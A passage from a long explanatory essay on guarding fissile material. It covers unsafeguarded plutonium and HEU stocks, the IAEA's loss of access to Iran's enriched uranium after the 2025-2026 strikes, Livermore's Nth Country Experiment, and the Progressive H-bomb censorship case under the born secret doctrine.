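| Under IAEA or Euratom safeguards | about 8 | about 150 |
| Share outside these safeguards | more than 99% | about 74% |

Euratom, the European nuclear community, has its own inspectors. In total, about 91% of the material is outside civilian safeguards. The panel's own total for monitored plutonium is slightly higher, at 165 tonnes, because it includes 15 tonnes of Russian weapon-grade plutonium that the United States may monitor under a 1997 agreement. The panel thinks it unlikely that Americans are inspecting that plutonium now.

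Material outside safeguards may still be heavily guarded. Most of it belongs to weapon programmes, and the states that run them have strong reasons to protect it. But other countries have to rely on those states' assurances, and even the size of the stocks is partly an estimate. An error of 0.01% in the world figure for plutonium would be 57 kilograms, or seven significant quantities.

Material declared as civilian is not always inspected. Britain has declared 501 kilograms of HEU as civilian, and none of it is under international safeguards. Some governments voluntarily send the IAEA annual figures for their civil plutonium. As of March 2026, China had not submitted figures for any year after 2016, according to IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026). In its last declaration, China reported 40.9 kilograms.

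The simplest way to reduce the burden of guarding fissile material would be to have less of it. In the 1990s the United States and Russia promised to eliminate some of their weapon material, but that effort has stalled. In May 2025 the United States ended its programme for diluting and disposing of surplus plutonium and offered the material to industry. Russia formally left the two countries' disposal agreement that October. France now says it will use material from dismantled weapons to make new ones if necessary.

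### Iran since June 2025

Inspectors had a detailed count of Iran's enriched uranium until they could no longer monitor it. Before June 2025 they visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June, when Israel began bombing those sites. Of this, 440.9 kilograms contained up to 60% uranium-235. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of that, and the agency estimated the rest from other information, including past operating records.

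Enriched to 60%, the 440.9 kilograms would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said that Iran could make as many as ten bombs from this material if it decided to, but that this did not mean Iran had a bomb. No other state that joined the NPT without nuclear weapons has produced uranium enriched to this level.

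The United States bombed three of the sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Iran and the agency agreed on new procedures in Cairo that September. Over the following months inspectors visited every undamaged plant except one still under construction, but Iran never let them into the bombed ones. Iran declared the Cairo agreement over in November. A second American and Israeli campaign began on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power plant, in June and again in September.

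The agency has had to rely on commercial satellite images to track the enriched uranium. One from 9 June 2025, four days before the first attack, shows a truck carrying 18 blue containers into a tunnel complex at Isfahan. The agency suspects they held HEU and believes more than 200 kilograms of the 60% material may be there. Grossi has acknowledged that he cannot confirm this, or even tell whether the agency's seals are still intact, according to CafeF's *Kho uranium làm giàu cao của Iran ở đâu* (2026), a Vietnamese summary of news agency reports.

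No inspector has seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared in 2025. The agency planned to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November 2026 it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it held any nuclear material, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. The rule on early design information is meant to prevent such surprises, but Iran stopped applying both that rule and the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

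In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency wrote that it "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of Iran's declared material. It has not found that Iran diverted anything, but Iran has refused the access inspectors need to rule out diversion.

Even if inspectors return, they might not be able to establish whether any uranium is missing. One significant quantity is about 42 kilograms of uranium at 60%, so they would have to account for more than 90% of the old stock to rule out a loss of that size. Some of the uranium may be under rubble or may have escaped when the plants were hit. According to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*, Iran owes the agency a special report on what happened to its material, which its safeguards agreement requires after events such as attacks and earthquakes. Without that report, inspectors would have to reconstruct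 a year and a half of movements from what is left.

Iran argues that normal inspections are impossible while the American president is threatening to bomb its nuclear sites again. JNS's *Iran* reports that the country's nuclear chief said at the end of November that the IAEA must condemn the strikes before it could demand access. The complaint has some basis, because the agency's member states have resolved that attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate international law, and Grossi has repeated that such sites must never be attacked. But he also insists that Iran cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances, and other governments cannot tell whether Iran is restricting access for security or to conceal something.

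Opponents of bombing nuclear sites often say that it destroys the plant but not the know-how. In Iran's case they are probably right, though no public evidence measures how much skill the country has lost. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged three enrichment plants. But Iran's engineers have run centrifuges for many years, having started with help from an illicit supply network, and copies of their drawings and data could survive. Israel also killed a number of Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025, and files can't replace their experience.

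The saying also leaves out the uranium, which is at least as important. The Arms Control Association judged in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* that the 60% enriched stock had likely survived the June strikes. The agency also does not know how many centrifuges Iran still has, because since February 2021 it has had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them. Bombing has delayed Iran's nuclear program, but outsiders cannot say by how much without counting the uranium and the centrifuges.

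### Detection, delay and response

Safeguards against diversion by a state, like fences and alarms against theft, work only if someone notices the attempt in time and acts to stop it. The International Atomic Energy Agency aims to check highly enriched uranium every month because a state with the necessary skills might need only weeks to turn it into weapon parts. By December 2026, Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% had gone about 18 months without a check.

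Safeguards worked in one sense, because the public knows that the inspectors are shut out, roughly how much uranium they last saw, and when they saw it. The response has been weaker. In September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* describes serious action there as unlikely, because Russia and China have vetoes and both voted against the report. Military action damaged the plants but also ended the almost daily inspections.

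Control of this kind can give other governments warning but not certainty, and the warning is more useful when a state diverting material still has a lot of work to do. A 2015 agreement, now defunct, limited Iran to uranium enriched to 3.67%. A state that diverted uranium at that level would have much more enrichment left to do than one that started from 60%, which is a short step from weapon grade. That would give other governments more time to find the enrichment plant and decide what to do.

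## The Nth Country Experiment

The case for guarding material depends on other people being able to work out a weapon design for themselves. Between 1964 and 1967, the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of the two American laboratories that designed nuclear weapons, tested this assumption with three young physicists. It asked them to design a bomb without giving them any secret information.

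The name "Nth Country Experiment" came from a worry about the spread of nuclear weapons. During the 1950s American intelligence analysts wondered which country would be the fourth to get them. After France became the fourth with a test in early 1960, analysts began to write about an "Nth country", meaning any of an unknown number still to come. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and China was a few months from its first test when the experiment began. Historians still know little about why Livermore decided to run it, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research group in Washington that publishes declassified documents.

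Civilian scientists managed the experiment at Livermore, which belonged to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency. Popular accounts often describe it as a military project. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) credits Pentagon officials with the idea, and *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003) corrects a newspaper that credited the US Army.

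### The rules

*Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967) reprints the memorandum that set out the designers' rules. James Frank, a veteran Livermore weapon designer, coordinated the technical side of the experiment. The aim was to find out whether "a few well trained people" could design a credible nuclear explosive with modest effort and no access to classified information. The explosive's yield, or explosive energy, had to be "militarily significant". The designers were given no number for this, only an instruction to imagine a small nation whose foreign relations would change noticeably if it had a few such weapons.

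The participants could read anything unclassified, as long as they recorded where each piece of information came from. They could also ask the laboratory for computing, literature searches and experiments, but had to state each problem precisely. The staff who answered stood in for the support groups a real country would have, and they too could use only information and techniques from the open literature.

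An informal committee monitored the work, and all discussion of its substance had to be in writing. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the committee feared giving things away through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions". Its members also tried not to volunteer information. Frank compared them to a New Englander who hears a tourist ask whether a road goes to Boston and answers "yes" without mentioning that the tourist is heading the wrong way.

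The designers worked inside the laboratory's fence and held clearances for weapon secrets, although nobody was supposed to show them any. They needed clearances because American law would treat their own ideas about bomb design as Restricted Data from the moment they thought of them. "The Progressive case and the law that treats weapon ideas as secret from birth" describes this doctrine.

The memorandum's last rule, which matters most for the argument about material, required the designers to assume that "any material may be fabricated in any shape". Its stated purpose was to keep procurement and fabrication problems out of the experiment. Frank thought that a country wanting a small stockpile faced two major technical problems, producing the material and designing the weapon. Livermore set aside the first to study the second alone, so the designers never had to find uranium, run a reactor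 or make any parts.

### Three physicists and three years

All three designers received their PhDs in 1964, and none had worked on nuclear weapons. David Dobson had studied atomic physics at Berkeley and had never taken a course in nuclear physics, though he had once seen a model of a chain reaction made of mousetraps and ping-pong balls. David Pipkorn had studied solids at the University of Illinois. Robert Selden had studied liquid helium at the University of Wisconsin, where he also took a one-semester course in experimental nuclear physics.

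Selden recalled being puzzled by his job interview. He was aware that he knew very little nuclear physics, so he tried to bring up as much as he could, but the interviewer did not seem to mind his lack of knowledge. He understood why only after he reached Livermore and heard about the experiment.

The three physicists were ignorant of weapons but very able. When someone at a later briefing asked whether any three physicists could have done the job, Frank suggested that they could not. Livermore was selective in hiring physicists and even more selective with postdoctoral researchers, and Frank put these three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs.

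Dobson and Pipkorn started in May 1964, working half-time on a project expected to take one year. Selden, an Army officer on assignment to the laboratory, joined them full time in March 1965. Pipkorn left the project in 1966 when he became a regular member of staff. The other two settled on a final design that September and submitted a complete report in December. The project took about three person-years of work over roughly two and a half years.

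The laboratory later estimated that almost half of that effort went into the final report and other documents. The designers estimated that the report took only about half a person-year, and said that writing it had improved their understanding of the weapon. The design alone therefore took roughly one and a half to two and a half person-years.

The participants had a complete first design by December 1965, but kept working because they expected to submit a better one within a month or two. The better design took most of another year. They later wrote that if they had known this, they would have submitted a design based on their earlier understanding.

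Having to put questions in writing also slowed them down. At first they delayed some questions and left out others because they did not want to look foolish to senior weapon designers. Later they spent a lot of time explaining what they already understood so that the committee could give a useful answer. Frank thought they also suffered from not having to defend their ideas, as scientists normally do, to equally talented colleagues with different training.

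The designers of 1964 had some advantages over the Manhattan Project, though it had more people, more experience and some of the best physicists in the world. They knew that a bomb could be built. General Groves had told Congress in 1945 that this was the big secret, and that the explosion itself had revealed it. They also had twenty years of publications on explosives, shock waves, nuclear physics and reactors. Governments had encouraged some of this literature. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) cites Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civil nuclear technology, and its Soviet equivalent.

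It is harder to judge whether working inside a weapon laboratory helped Dobson and Selden. They listed every building they had visited and every remark that might have been a hint. Selden once heard someone in the next office say "detonation" and decided that he had better leave. They took such remarks seriously only because people at Livermore knew weapon design, and noted that the same remarks would have meant nothing from someone who didn't. The Department of Energy has withheld part of the list, so outsiders can't check all of it. But Dobson and Selden also pointed out that a real country would probably put much more effort than they did into finding out what Livermore was doing.

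### The choice of weapon

Before Selden joined them, Dobson and Pipkorn decided to design a plutonium implosion weapon rather than a uranium gun-type weapon. Their imaginary country could pay to produce only one fissile material. They chose plutonium because producing it would also give the country reactor technology, which they thought would help its economy in the long run. They believed that implosion had more potential for later development, and they admitted that they found it a more challenging and appealing problem. They said they could have submitted a gun-type design much sooner.

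F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, two Livermore physicists who wrote a critique of the design for Frank's report, thought the designers had followed their own tastes in preferring the more interesting problem. They considered this logical for a scientist, but thought a government might want quick results. They also doubted that a real country would ask its bomb designers to make decisions about the national economy.

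This criticism is fair, and it makes three person-years a poor estimate of the minimum effort. A country in a hurry that already had HEU could have picked the easier problem, while one with only plutonium would have had to solve the harder one. The design effort therefore depends partly on which material a country can get.

### What the material would have cost

The experiment did not address how a country would obtain fissile material, but in an appendix to the report, C. R. Henry estimated what an Nth country would have to spend to make five to ten weapons a year. He assumed a weapon complex of about ten buildings and 400 staff, including explosives plants and workshops, and treated the reactor and processing plants separately. A typical estimate for plants that could produce about 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, or roughly six significant quantities, was $60 million. Running them would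 cost about $10 million a year, including the salaries of several hundred people and 100 tons of uranium. Henry described plutonium production as the major expense of the weapon.

The appendix contains no comparable figure for the cost of the design, but we can make a rough one. Suppose that a physicist cost $50,000 a year including overheads, a generous figure for the 1960s chosen for illustration:

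3 person-years × $50,000 = $150,000

$60,000,000 ÷ $150,000 = 400

Building the plutonium plants would have cost 400 times as much as designing the weapon, and running them would have cost as much as the whole design every five or six days. The design figure excludes the computers and the Livermore staff who ran calculations. Even if including them made the design ten times as expensive, building the plants would still have cost 40 times as much.

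Henry's cost estimate was rough, and he called it minimal. He based it on the prices of several civil power reactors and a document from Savannah River, an American site that produced plutonium. That document listed a cost of $95 million to $135 million for a reactor twice the size of the one he assumed. He did not estimate how long the facilities would take to build. But no plausible correction to his figures would make the design cost more than the facilities.

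By these figures, secrecy about weapon design would have done little to force other countries to spend more, which is an old argument for it. If secrecy had made the design work take five times as long, the extra cost in this example would have been $600,000, or 1% of the price of the plutonium plants, a small addition for a government that could afford the plants. Secrecy about how to produce plutonium could have mattered more, because mistakes there are expensive. A longer design effort could also matter to a small country, which might have very few physicists of this quality, even if the salaries did not.

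### Would the bomb have worked?

Livermore "tested" the design on 10 April 1967 without an explosion. It told the designers to assume that somebody had tested their device, and gave them the results. The committee held a small party and baked a cake with the words "Welcome to the Club", because the imaginary country had become the world's sixth nuclear power.

Dobson and Selden then spent more than a year briefing officials and scientists, including people at the CIA, the State Department and Los Alamos. They presented their work in the style of *The Huntley-Brinkley Report*, a television news programme. Dobson told journalists decades later that Frank took them aside after their last briefing at Livermore and said the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

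Frank was well placed to know, because he had played a central part in developing the warhead for the Polaris missile and had seen the laboratory's evaluation. But this account of his remark relies on Dobson's memory, and it does not fit well with the documents. Dobson recalled that he and his partner did not know until then whether their design could work, but according to Frank's 1967 summary report, they had already received the test results.

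The written critique is less encouraging. Eby and Germain reported that Livermore's detailed calculations, which used computer codes the designers did not have, did not match two of the designers' numbers. They also agreed with the designers' admission that the design team had very little firm information about the criticality of its system, meaning the conditions under which it would sustain a chain reaction. Because the result was extremely sensitive, Eby and Germain thought confidence in the expected yield was "unwarranted". The Department of Energy has removed most of the surrounding text, including the numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how large the discrepancies were.

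Wellerstein (2012) used these fragments in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* to argue that citing the experiment as proof that nuclear weapons are easy to design is unwarranted and perhaps misleading. He found nothing in the summary report to suggest that anyone except the designers expected the weapon to perform as planned. He saw no evidence that it would have worked, though he did not claim that it would have failed. In his view, the hardest part of designing a weapon since the Manhattan Project has been knowing that it will do what its designers expect. American and Soviet designers got that confidence from many test explosions, which they used to correct their calculations.

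Wellerstein also complained that "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima" is a rather empty phrase. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equivalent to 15,000 tons of TNT. If the phrase allows a factor of three either way, it covers yields from 5 to 45 kilotons. Wellerstein says his hunch is that the design would have produced a few kilotons at most. That is not far below the bottom of Frank's range, so the two men may disagree less than they seem to.

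People could still disagree about whether the experiment succeeded, depending on what yield they consider "militarily significant". Wellerstein takes the phrase to mean about a dozen kilotons. A 3-kiloton bomb would fall well short of that, but it would still be a nuclear weapon, and other governments would treat the country that had it as nuclear-armed.

### What the release of January 2025 adds

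The Department of Energy partly declassified the summary report in the 1990s at the request of the National Security Archive. The experiment became widely known in 2003, when journalists interviewed the designers. In January 2025 the archive published two more documents, a heavily censored copy of the 1969 report on the briefings and a State Department announcement of a briefing for its staff and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

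The documents strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded, and Wellerstein could no longer say that only the physicists who designed the bomb believed in it. Dobson and colleagues print Frank's introduction to the briefings, in which he says that the only two unclassified facts about the experiment were that it had used only unclassified sources and that it had been successful. Frank was speaking on the laboratory's behalf to audiences that included weapon designers. In the State Department announcement, Robert Fulton, an official who had already heard the briefing, wrote that the physicists had achieved "a workable nuclear weapons design".

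But neither statement includes a number. Fulton was repeating what he had heard at a briefing by the designers. Frank could have called the experiment a success even if the yield was much lower than predicted, because the goal was a "credible" design and nobody had defined what yield was enough. He had also run the technical side of the project, so he was well informed but hardly neutral.

The same documents include the answer about the top quartile and a remark by Frank on how little stolen blueprints would convey (see "Why a design is not yet a weapon"). They do not include the results of the test. The department has also withheld the list of publications the designers used and nearly everything about the design. The archive has appealed, arguing that reviewers may have censored facts the department had already released. The archive's collection also lacks the designers' full report. Durso,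 a member of the public, requested it from the Department of Energy, which was due to answer by 23 October 2019. The public page for his request lists it as awaiting a response.

This secrecy does not show that the design was good, because Restricted Data covers good and bad designs alike, and reviewers have little reason to say publicly which is which.

On the evidence so far, the design would probably have produced a nuclear explosion of some size. It is much less likely that the designers could have predicted how big it would be. They thought their weapon was credible without a test, and Eby and Germain disagreed with them most clearly on this point.

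### What the experiment supports

The experiment is fairly good evidence that people other than the original inventors can design a nuclear weapon. By the mid-1960s, three talented physicists with no weapons background had used library books to produce a design that an experienced weapon designer thought would work. They needed a few years, part-time, and the help of a good computing centre.

Nautilus goes much further, concluding that any country with a library, machined metal and electronics could design a nuclear weapon, and that the experiment showed fissile material to be the limiting factor. The conclusion about material may well be true, but the experiment could not have shown it, because the weapon designers assumed from the first day that they had all the material they wanted. Better evidence comes from Henry's cost estimates and from the trouble real countries have had producing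 fissile material.

The worked example in "The argument for guarding material rather than designs" multiplied three chances: getting the material, having a usable design, and building a weapon that works. Livermore's rules set the chances of getting the material and making the parts to 1. That left only the chance of producing a design, and the laboratory ran a single trial:

1 × (chance of a usable design) × 1

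One success in one trial is weak evidence of how likely such a team is to succeed. By the usual statistical standard, it rules out only chances below about 5%. Frank's comment about the top quartile also suggests that an average team would have done worse, but he can't have had much evidence for this, since nobody repeated the experiment with average physicists.

Unlike Livermore's imaginary country, a real one could assign more people, let them argue with one another, and learn from building and testing each part. The designers thought that submitting a final design on paper was in some ways harder than preparing one for a test they could take part in. But a real country would also need its own computers and explosives specialists, and its engineers could not assume they could get every part in whatever shape they wanted. Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden wrote that assessing how hard it would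 be for a country to develop a nuclear capability was "clearly outside the scope" of their work.

The result does not extend to thermonuclear weapons either. The designers saw no way to produce a credible thermonuclear design without testing. They added that they had felt much the same about fission weapons at the start, so further study might have changed their minds. They also expected China to test a thermonuclear weapon within about a year of their December 1966 report, and China did so in June 1967.

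After the attacks of September 2001, the designers worried about nuclear terrorism. Selden, who had become a career weapon designer, thought a terrorist group could build a bomb if it had technical skill and a lot of resources. Wellerstein considers the experiment of little use on this question because Livermore wanted to know about small nations with armies and foreign policies. Terrorists could do terrible damage with a much smaller explosion and would have no reason to choose a problem because it was interesting. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History also cites the political scientist John Mueller, who doubts that terrorist groups would invest in such a project. Al-Qaeda reportedly set aside only $2,000 to $4,000 for research on weapons of mass destruction, mostly chemical ones.

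Keeping designs secret still has some value. Burr works to get government documents declassified, yet he found it hard to fault the Department of Energy for withholding the details of the designers' report. He regards access to fissile material as the most significant barrier. But a group that had obtained the material would benefit most from a good design, and the report could save it some of the three person-years the designers spent.

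### John Aristotle Phillips

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a student paper describing a crude plutonium bomb. The paper is much weaker evidence than the Nth Country Experiment, though people often mention the two together. Phillips worked alone, using published sources and telephone calls to companies, and no weapon laboratory evaluated his design. His supervisor, the physicist Freeman Dyson, gave him an A but later wrote that the design was far too sketchy for anyone to meaningfully ask whether it would explode. He was frightened instead by how quickly a twenty-year-old had gathered the information.

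The newspapers called Phillips "the A-Bomb Kid". Lange recalls in *Rally 'Round the Cannon* that Princeton argued for months about whether his design would work and who was guarding the world's plutonium. Phillips had hoped for the argument about plutonium. He had read the views of Theodore Taylor, a former weapon designer who believed that the material was the only real barrier to a crude bomb, and he wanted to show that the government should guard it better. Much of the press coverage focused instead on how he had obtained the "secrets", and some implied that he had built a bomb.

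## The Progressive case and the law that treats weapon ideas as secret from birth

Phillips used only published sources and a telephone, yet the US government could arguably have banned his paper. Goodale (1979) drew that conclusion in *'Born Classified'*, a column for the *New York Law Journal*, from the government's own reading of the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. Two weeks earlier, at the government's request, a federal judge had stopped a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The dispute lasted six months and gives some idea of how well a law can protect a weapon idea that private citizens can work out.

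### Restricted Data and the born secret doctrine

Congress created the category of Restricted Data in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The category covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except data the Atomic Energy Commission decided it could safely publish. A new Act in 1954 added weapon design to the definition and otherwise changed it only slightly, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, a detailed guide to American secrecy rules.

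Information that fits the definition is Restricted Data as soon as it exists. Officials do not have to put it in the category and can only take it out. This doctrine is known as "born secret" or "born classified". The Act does not call the data classified, but it sets out how to declassify it, which implies that it is.

Most other American secrets depend on an order from the president, and the two systems differ in several ways.

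| | Secrets under a presidential order | Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress |
| When secrecy begins | When an official decides that the information qualifies | When the information first exists |
| Whose information | The government's | Anyone's |
| How secrecy ends | An official decision, or sometimes a fixed date | An official decision only |

The law therefore applies to people who have never seen a government document. Suppose a chemist working at home discovers a better way to enrich uranium. Her notes are Restricted Data as soon as she writes them. The Act does not forbid her to have the idea, but she could go to prison for up to ten years for explaining it to a colleague if she had reason to believe the information would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country. Quist points out that such a person might not be allowed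 to keep her own work, because she has no security clearance. The designers in the Nth Country Experiment needed clearances for the same reason.

The first draft of the 1946 Act was narrower. It would have left basic science alone and restricted only the related technical information, but the two proved hard to separate. News of Soviet spying then arrived while Congress was still working on the bill. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, reports that General Groves leaked the story of a spy ring in Canada, and that the restricted data category might never have existed otherwise. The book, a history of American nuclear secrecy since the Second World War, also describes the alternatives people considered at the time. Robert Oppenheimer, one of Lilienthal's consultants, wanted a system that focused more on nuclear materials than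 on knowledge in documents.

In 1954 he got some of what he wanted. The first Act was based on the assumption that helping other countries build reactors would help them build bombs. The second allowed such help and relied on safeguards, with inspectors watching what came out of the reactors, to keep the material out of weapons. It also let the commission release information that posed no "undue risk", a looser test than the one in the first Act. The United States was now sharing a good deal of knowledge about reactors, but the born secret doctrine stayed in place.

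For three decades the government enforced the doctrine mostly by asking people to comply, and it never had to defend the doctrine in court. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine agreed, and destroyed the printing plates and 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s the commission asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, and they did.

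### The article and the injunction

*The Progressive*, a magazine published in Madison, Wisconsin, sold about 40,000 copies a month and often covered the arms race. In 1978 its editors, Erwin Knoll and Samuel Day, asked the freelance writer Howard Morland for an article on government secrecy. Morland was an Air Force veteran who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. It had annoyed him that Herbert York, a former head of Livermore, criticised secrecy in a book on the hydrogen bomb but still withheld what he called the "one truly central technological fact". According to Wellerstein's *From classified to commonplace*, Morland set out to find that fact himself.

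Morland read encyclopedias and congressional records, visited weapon plants and museums, and interviewed officials and scientists. Wellerstein says this took two years. DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues (1981) write in *Born Secret* that the work on the article itself took six months. Their book is the fullest inside account, but they were not neutral, because they reviewed Morland's draft and later helped the defence. All four were physicists at Argonne National Laboratory, which does not design weapons.

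When they first read the draft in February 1979, they could not tell how close it was to a real weapon. It contained some ideas they had not thought of, some obvious mistakes, and none of the numbers a designer would need. They estimated that a country starting from it would still have to spend billions of dollars on development. Most thought it was harmless. One, George Stanford, warned Day that it might take some of the mystique out of the hydrogen bomb and so encourage somebody to try building one. Day replied that he wanted to remove the mystique, because he thought it did nothing to stop foreign governments and only kept Americans from asking questions.

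A graduate student gave a copy of the draft to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT. Rathjens asked the magazine not to print it, and when the editors refused, he sent it to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the commission's secrets. On 27 February the editors also sent the department a copy and asked it to check the facts.

Officials told them that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, Knoll said at the meeting that he was "incredulous" that a writer with Morland's background could so easily uncover what might be the country's most important secret. The magazine turned down the offer on 7 March, and the government sued the next day. On 9 March, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Milwaukee, issued a temporary restraining order.

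The full hearing took place on 26 March. Warren first offered both sides a panel of five mediators, made up of two weapon scientists, two people from the media and a chairman with legal experience. He said he would forbid publication until the case was decided if either side refused by two o'clock that afternoon. The two sides did not agree on mediation, so he issued the injunction. Most accounts therefore date the injunction to 26 March, but the published opinion is dated 28 March, when Warren signed his formal findings.

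### Judge Warren's reasoning

American courts very rarely allow prior restraint, the forbidding of publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) decided that Morland's article met this test. He compared it to a report of troop movements in wartime, which the Court had said in 1931 a government could suppress.

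Warren first had to find that the article contained something new. He accepted that some of it had already appeared in scattered public sources. But he could not find other concepts in public sources, and he believed that nobody had yet published a correct description of the type of design used in American weapons. The magazine answered that any diligent reader could find the same information. Theodore Postol, another of the Argonne physicists, swore two affidavits that traced several of the concepts to public sources. Goodale objected more broadly, writing that every invention combines public facts, so if a new combination can be secret, any invention in the atomic field belongs to the government.

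Warren was not a physicist, and in judging whether the article's ideas were new, he was impressed by an affidavit from Bethe, who had directed the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war. Bethe swore that the article described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons, and he did not believe that scientists outside the government programmes knew these ideas.

Bethe was an excellent judge of whether Morland was right, but less well placed to say what outsiders could discover. Ray Kidder, who had once held extensive responsibility for thermonuclear design at Livermore, sided with the magazine. The Argonne physicists thought that the ideas new to them would certainly occur to any well-qualified group assigned to the problem. Postol had used Bethe's own article on the hydrogen bomb as one of his sources. A week after the injunction, Kidder sent Bethe more documents that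 he thought bore "directly and importantly" on the case. Morland (2002) published the covering letter, which the government kept secret until 2001.

Judge Warren then argued that working out a secret takes skill as well as sources. He cited the British physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from photographs in *Life* magazine. Taylor's method needs little more than the size of the fireball, the time since the explosion and the density of the air. Thousands of people had seen the pictures without learning the yield, so Warren concluded that information could be on a news-stand and still not be obvious. Morland had likewise needed to ask the right questions and make the right guesses.

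This is true, but it helps the defence at least as much. A government that wants a hydrogen bomb will employ people like Taylor, so secrecy that stops only less able readers protects little. Taylor was also a poor example of an outsider, since he had worked on blast waves for the British government during the war and had advised Los Alamos.

Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide. He accepted that a hydrogen bomb needs a large, sophisticated industry and a group of imaginative scientists, and wrote that nobody builds one "in the basement". But he worried that the article might save a medium-sized country time by letting it "by-pass blind alleys". To show how long a simple mistake can last, he described a French team in the late 1930s that left part of the chain reaction out of its equations, an error that no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. He also observed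 that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test.

The defence could reply that saving a country time falls far short of "direct, immediate" damage. The country would still need the industry, the scientists and a working fission bomb to set off the fusion. The figure of five countries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Few countries had the hydrogen bomb mainly because few had got far enough to try building one, and the five that had it were the only ones that had openly built up nuclear arsenals. All five had worked out the design without Morland's article.

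Warren found that the article "could" help a medium-sized country move faster, and then that it "could materially reduce" the time certain countries needed. His last finding was that publication "will result" in direct, immediate and irreparable damage. He gave no evidence to justify the change from "could" to "will", and named no country that was in a position to benefit.

Warren seems to have decided the matter by considering which mistake could be corrected. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could reverse the decision. He was right that publication cannot be undone, and he thought that wrongly allowing it might help to bring about "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

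But the argument leaves out how likely each mistake is. Suppose that annihilation is a million times as bad as censoring one article, a figure chosen for illustration. If *p* is the chance that the article leads to annihilation, then censorship is the better choice whenever

*p* × 1,000,000 > 1

or in other words whenever the chance is greater than one in a million. No editor could prove that an article about nuclear weapons was safer than that. With a large enough disaster on one side, the same reasoning would justify suppressing almost anything. The lawyers for the *New York Times* had anticipated this in 1971. They argued that the chance of disaster must be "very high, near to certainty", or the exception would swallow the rule.

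Warren also saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed technical details to debate nuclear policy. Morland and Knoll thought the details were essential because they would show that the secrecy was useless. Even the Argonne physicists had felt, on first reading the draft, that Morland could make his case against secrecy with much less detail.

The Atomic Energy Act forbids people to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" Restricted Data and does not mention publishing. Goodale noted that judges in the Pentagon Papers case had refused to read "communicate" as "publish" in the very similar Espionage Act. In his ruling, Warren read "communicate" in the Atomic Energy Act to include publishing, and found that the Act was neither vague nor too broad. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act, so his decision did not rest entirely on the born secret doctrine.

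### How the case collapsed

The government could win its injunction only by persuading a judge that the article was accurate and important. It made part of that case in public affidavits, in which officials swore that Morland's description was essentially correct, though incomplete. DeVolpi and colleagues write that neither they nor anyone else could have worked this out from public information. In a letter to Senator John Glenn, who chaired a subcommittee on nuclear proliferation, they complained that the government had breached its own security. After five or six weeks the subcommittee sent the letter to the Department of Energy for comment, and the department classified it. The *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, defied a government order and printed it. According to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, an entry in a university's encyclopedia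 of the First Amendment, seven newspapers published the letter.

Meanwhile the defence had learned that the government had mistakenly declassified a revealing 1956 report on weapons. The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction. He refused, in an opinion so secret that the defendants could not get permission to read it. The Court of Appeals in Chicago and the Supreme Court refused to speed up the case, and three appeal judges heard it on 13 September. By then the government had stopped relying on the standard from the Pentagon Papers case and was arguing that the First Amendment does not protect technical information.

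The final setback for the government came from Charles Hansen, a 32-year-old computer programmer in California. As a hobby, he had been running a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public information. He submitted the entries to the Department of Energy, and the winner would be the first one the department classified. He worked out his own design without having seen Morland's and described it in a letter to Senator Charles Percy. He wanted to show how much an amateur could deduce, and to ask why the government had not prosecuted some prominent insiders who, he claimed, had given away real secrets.

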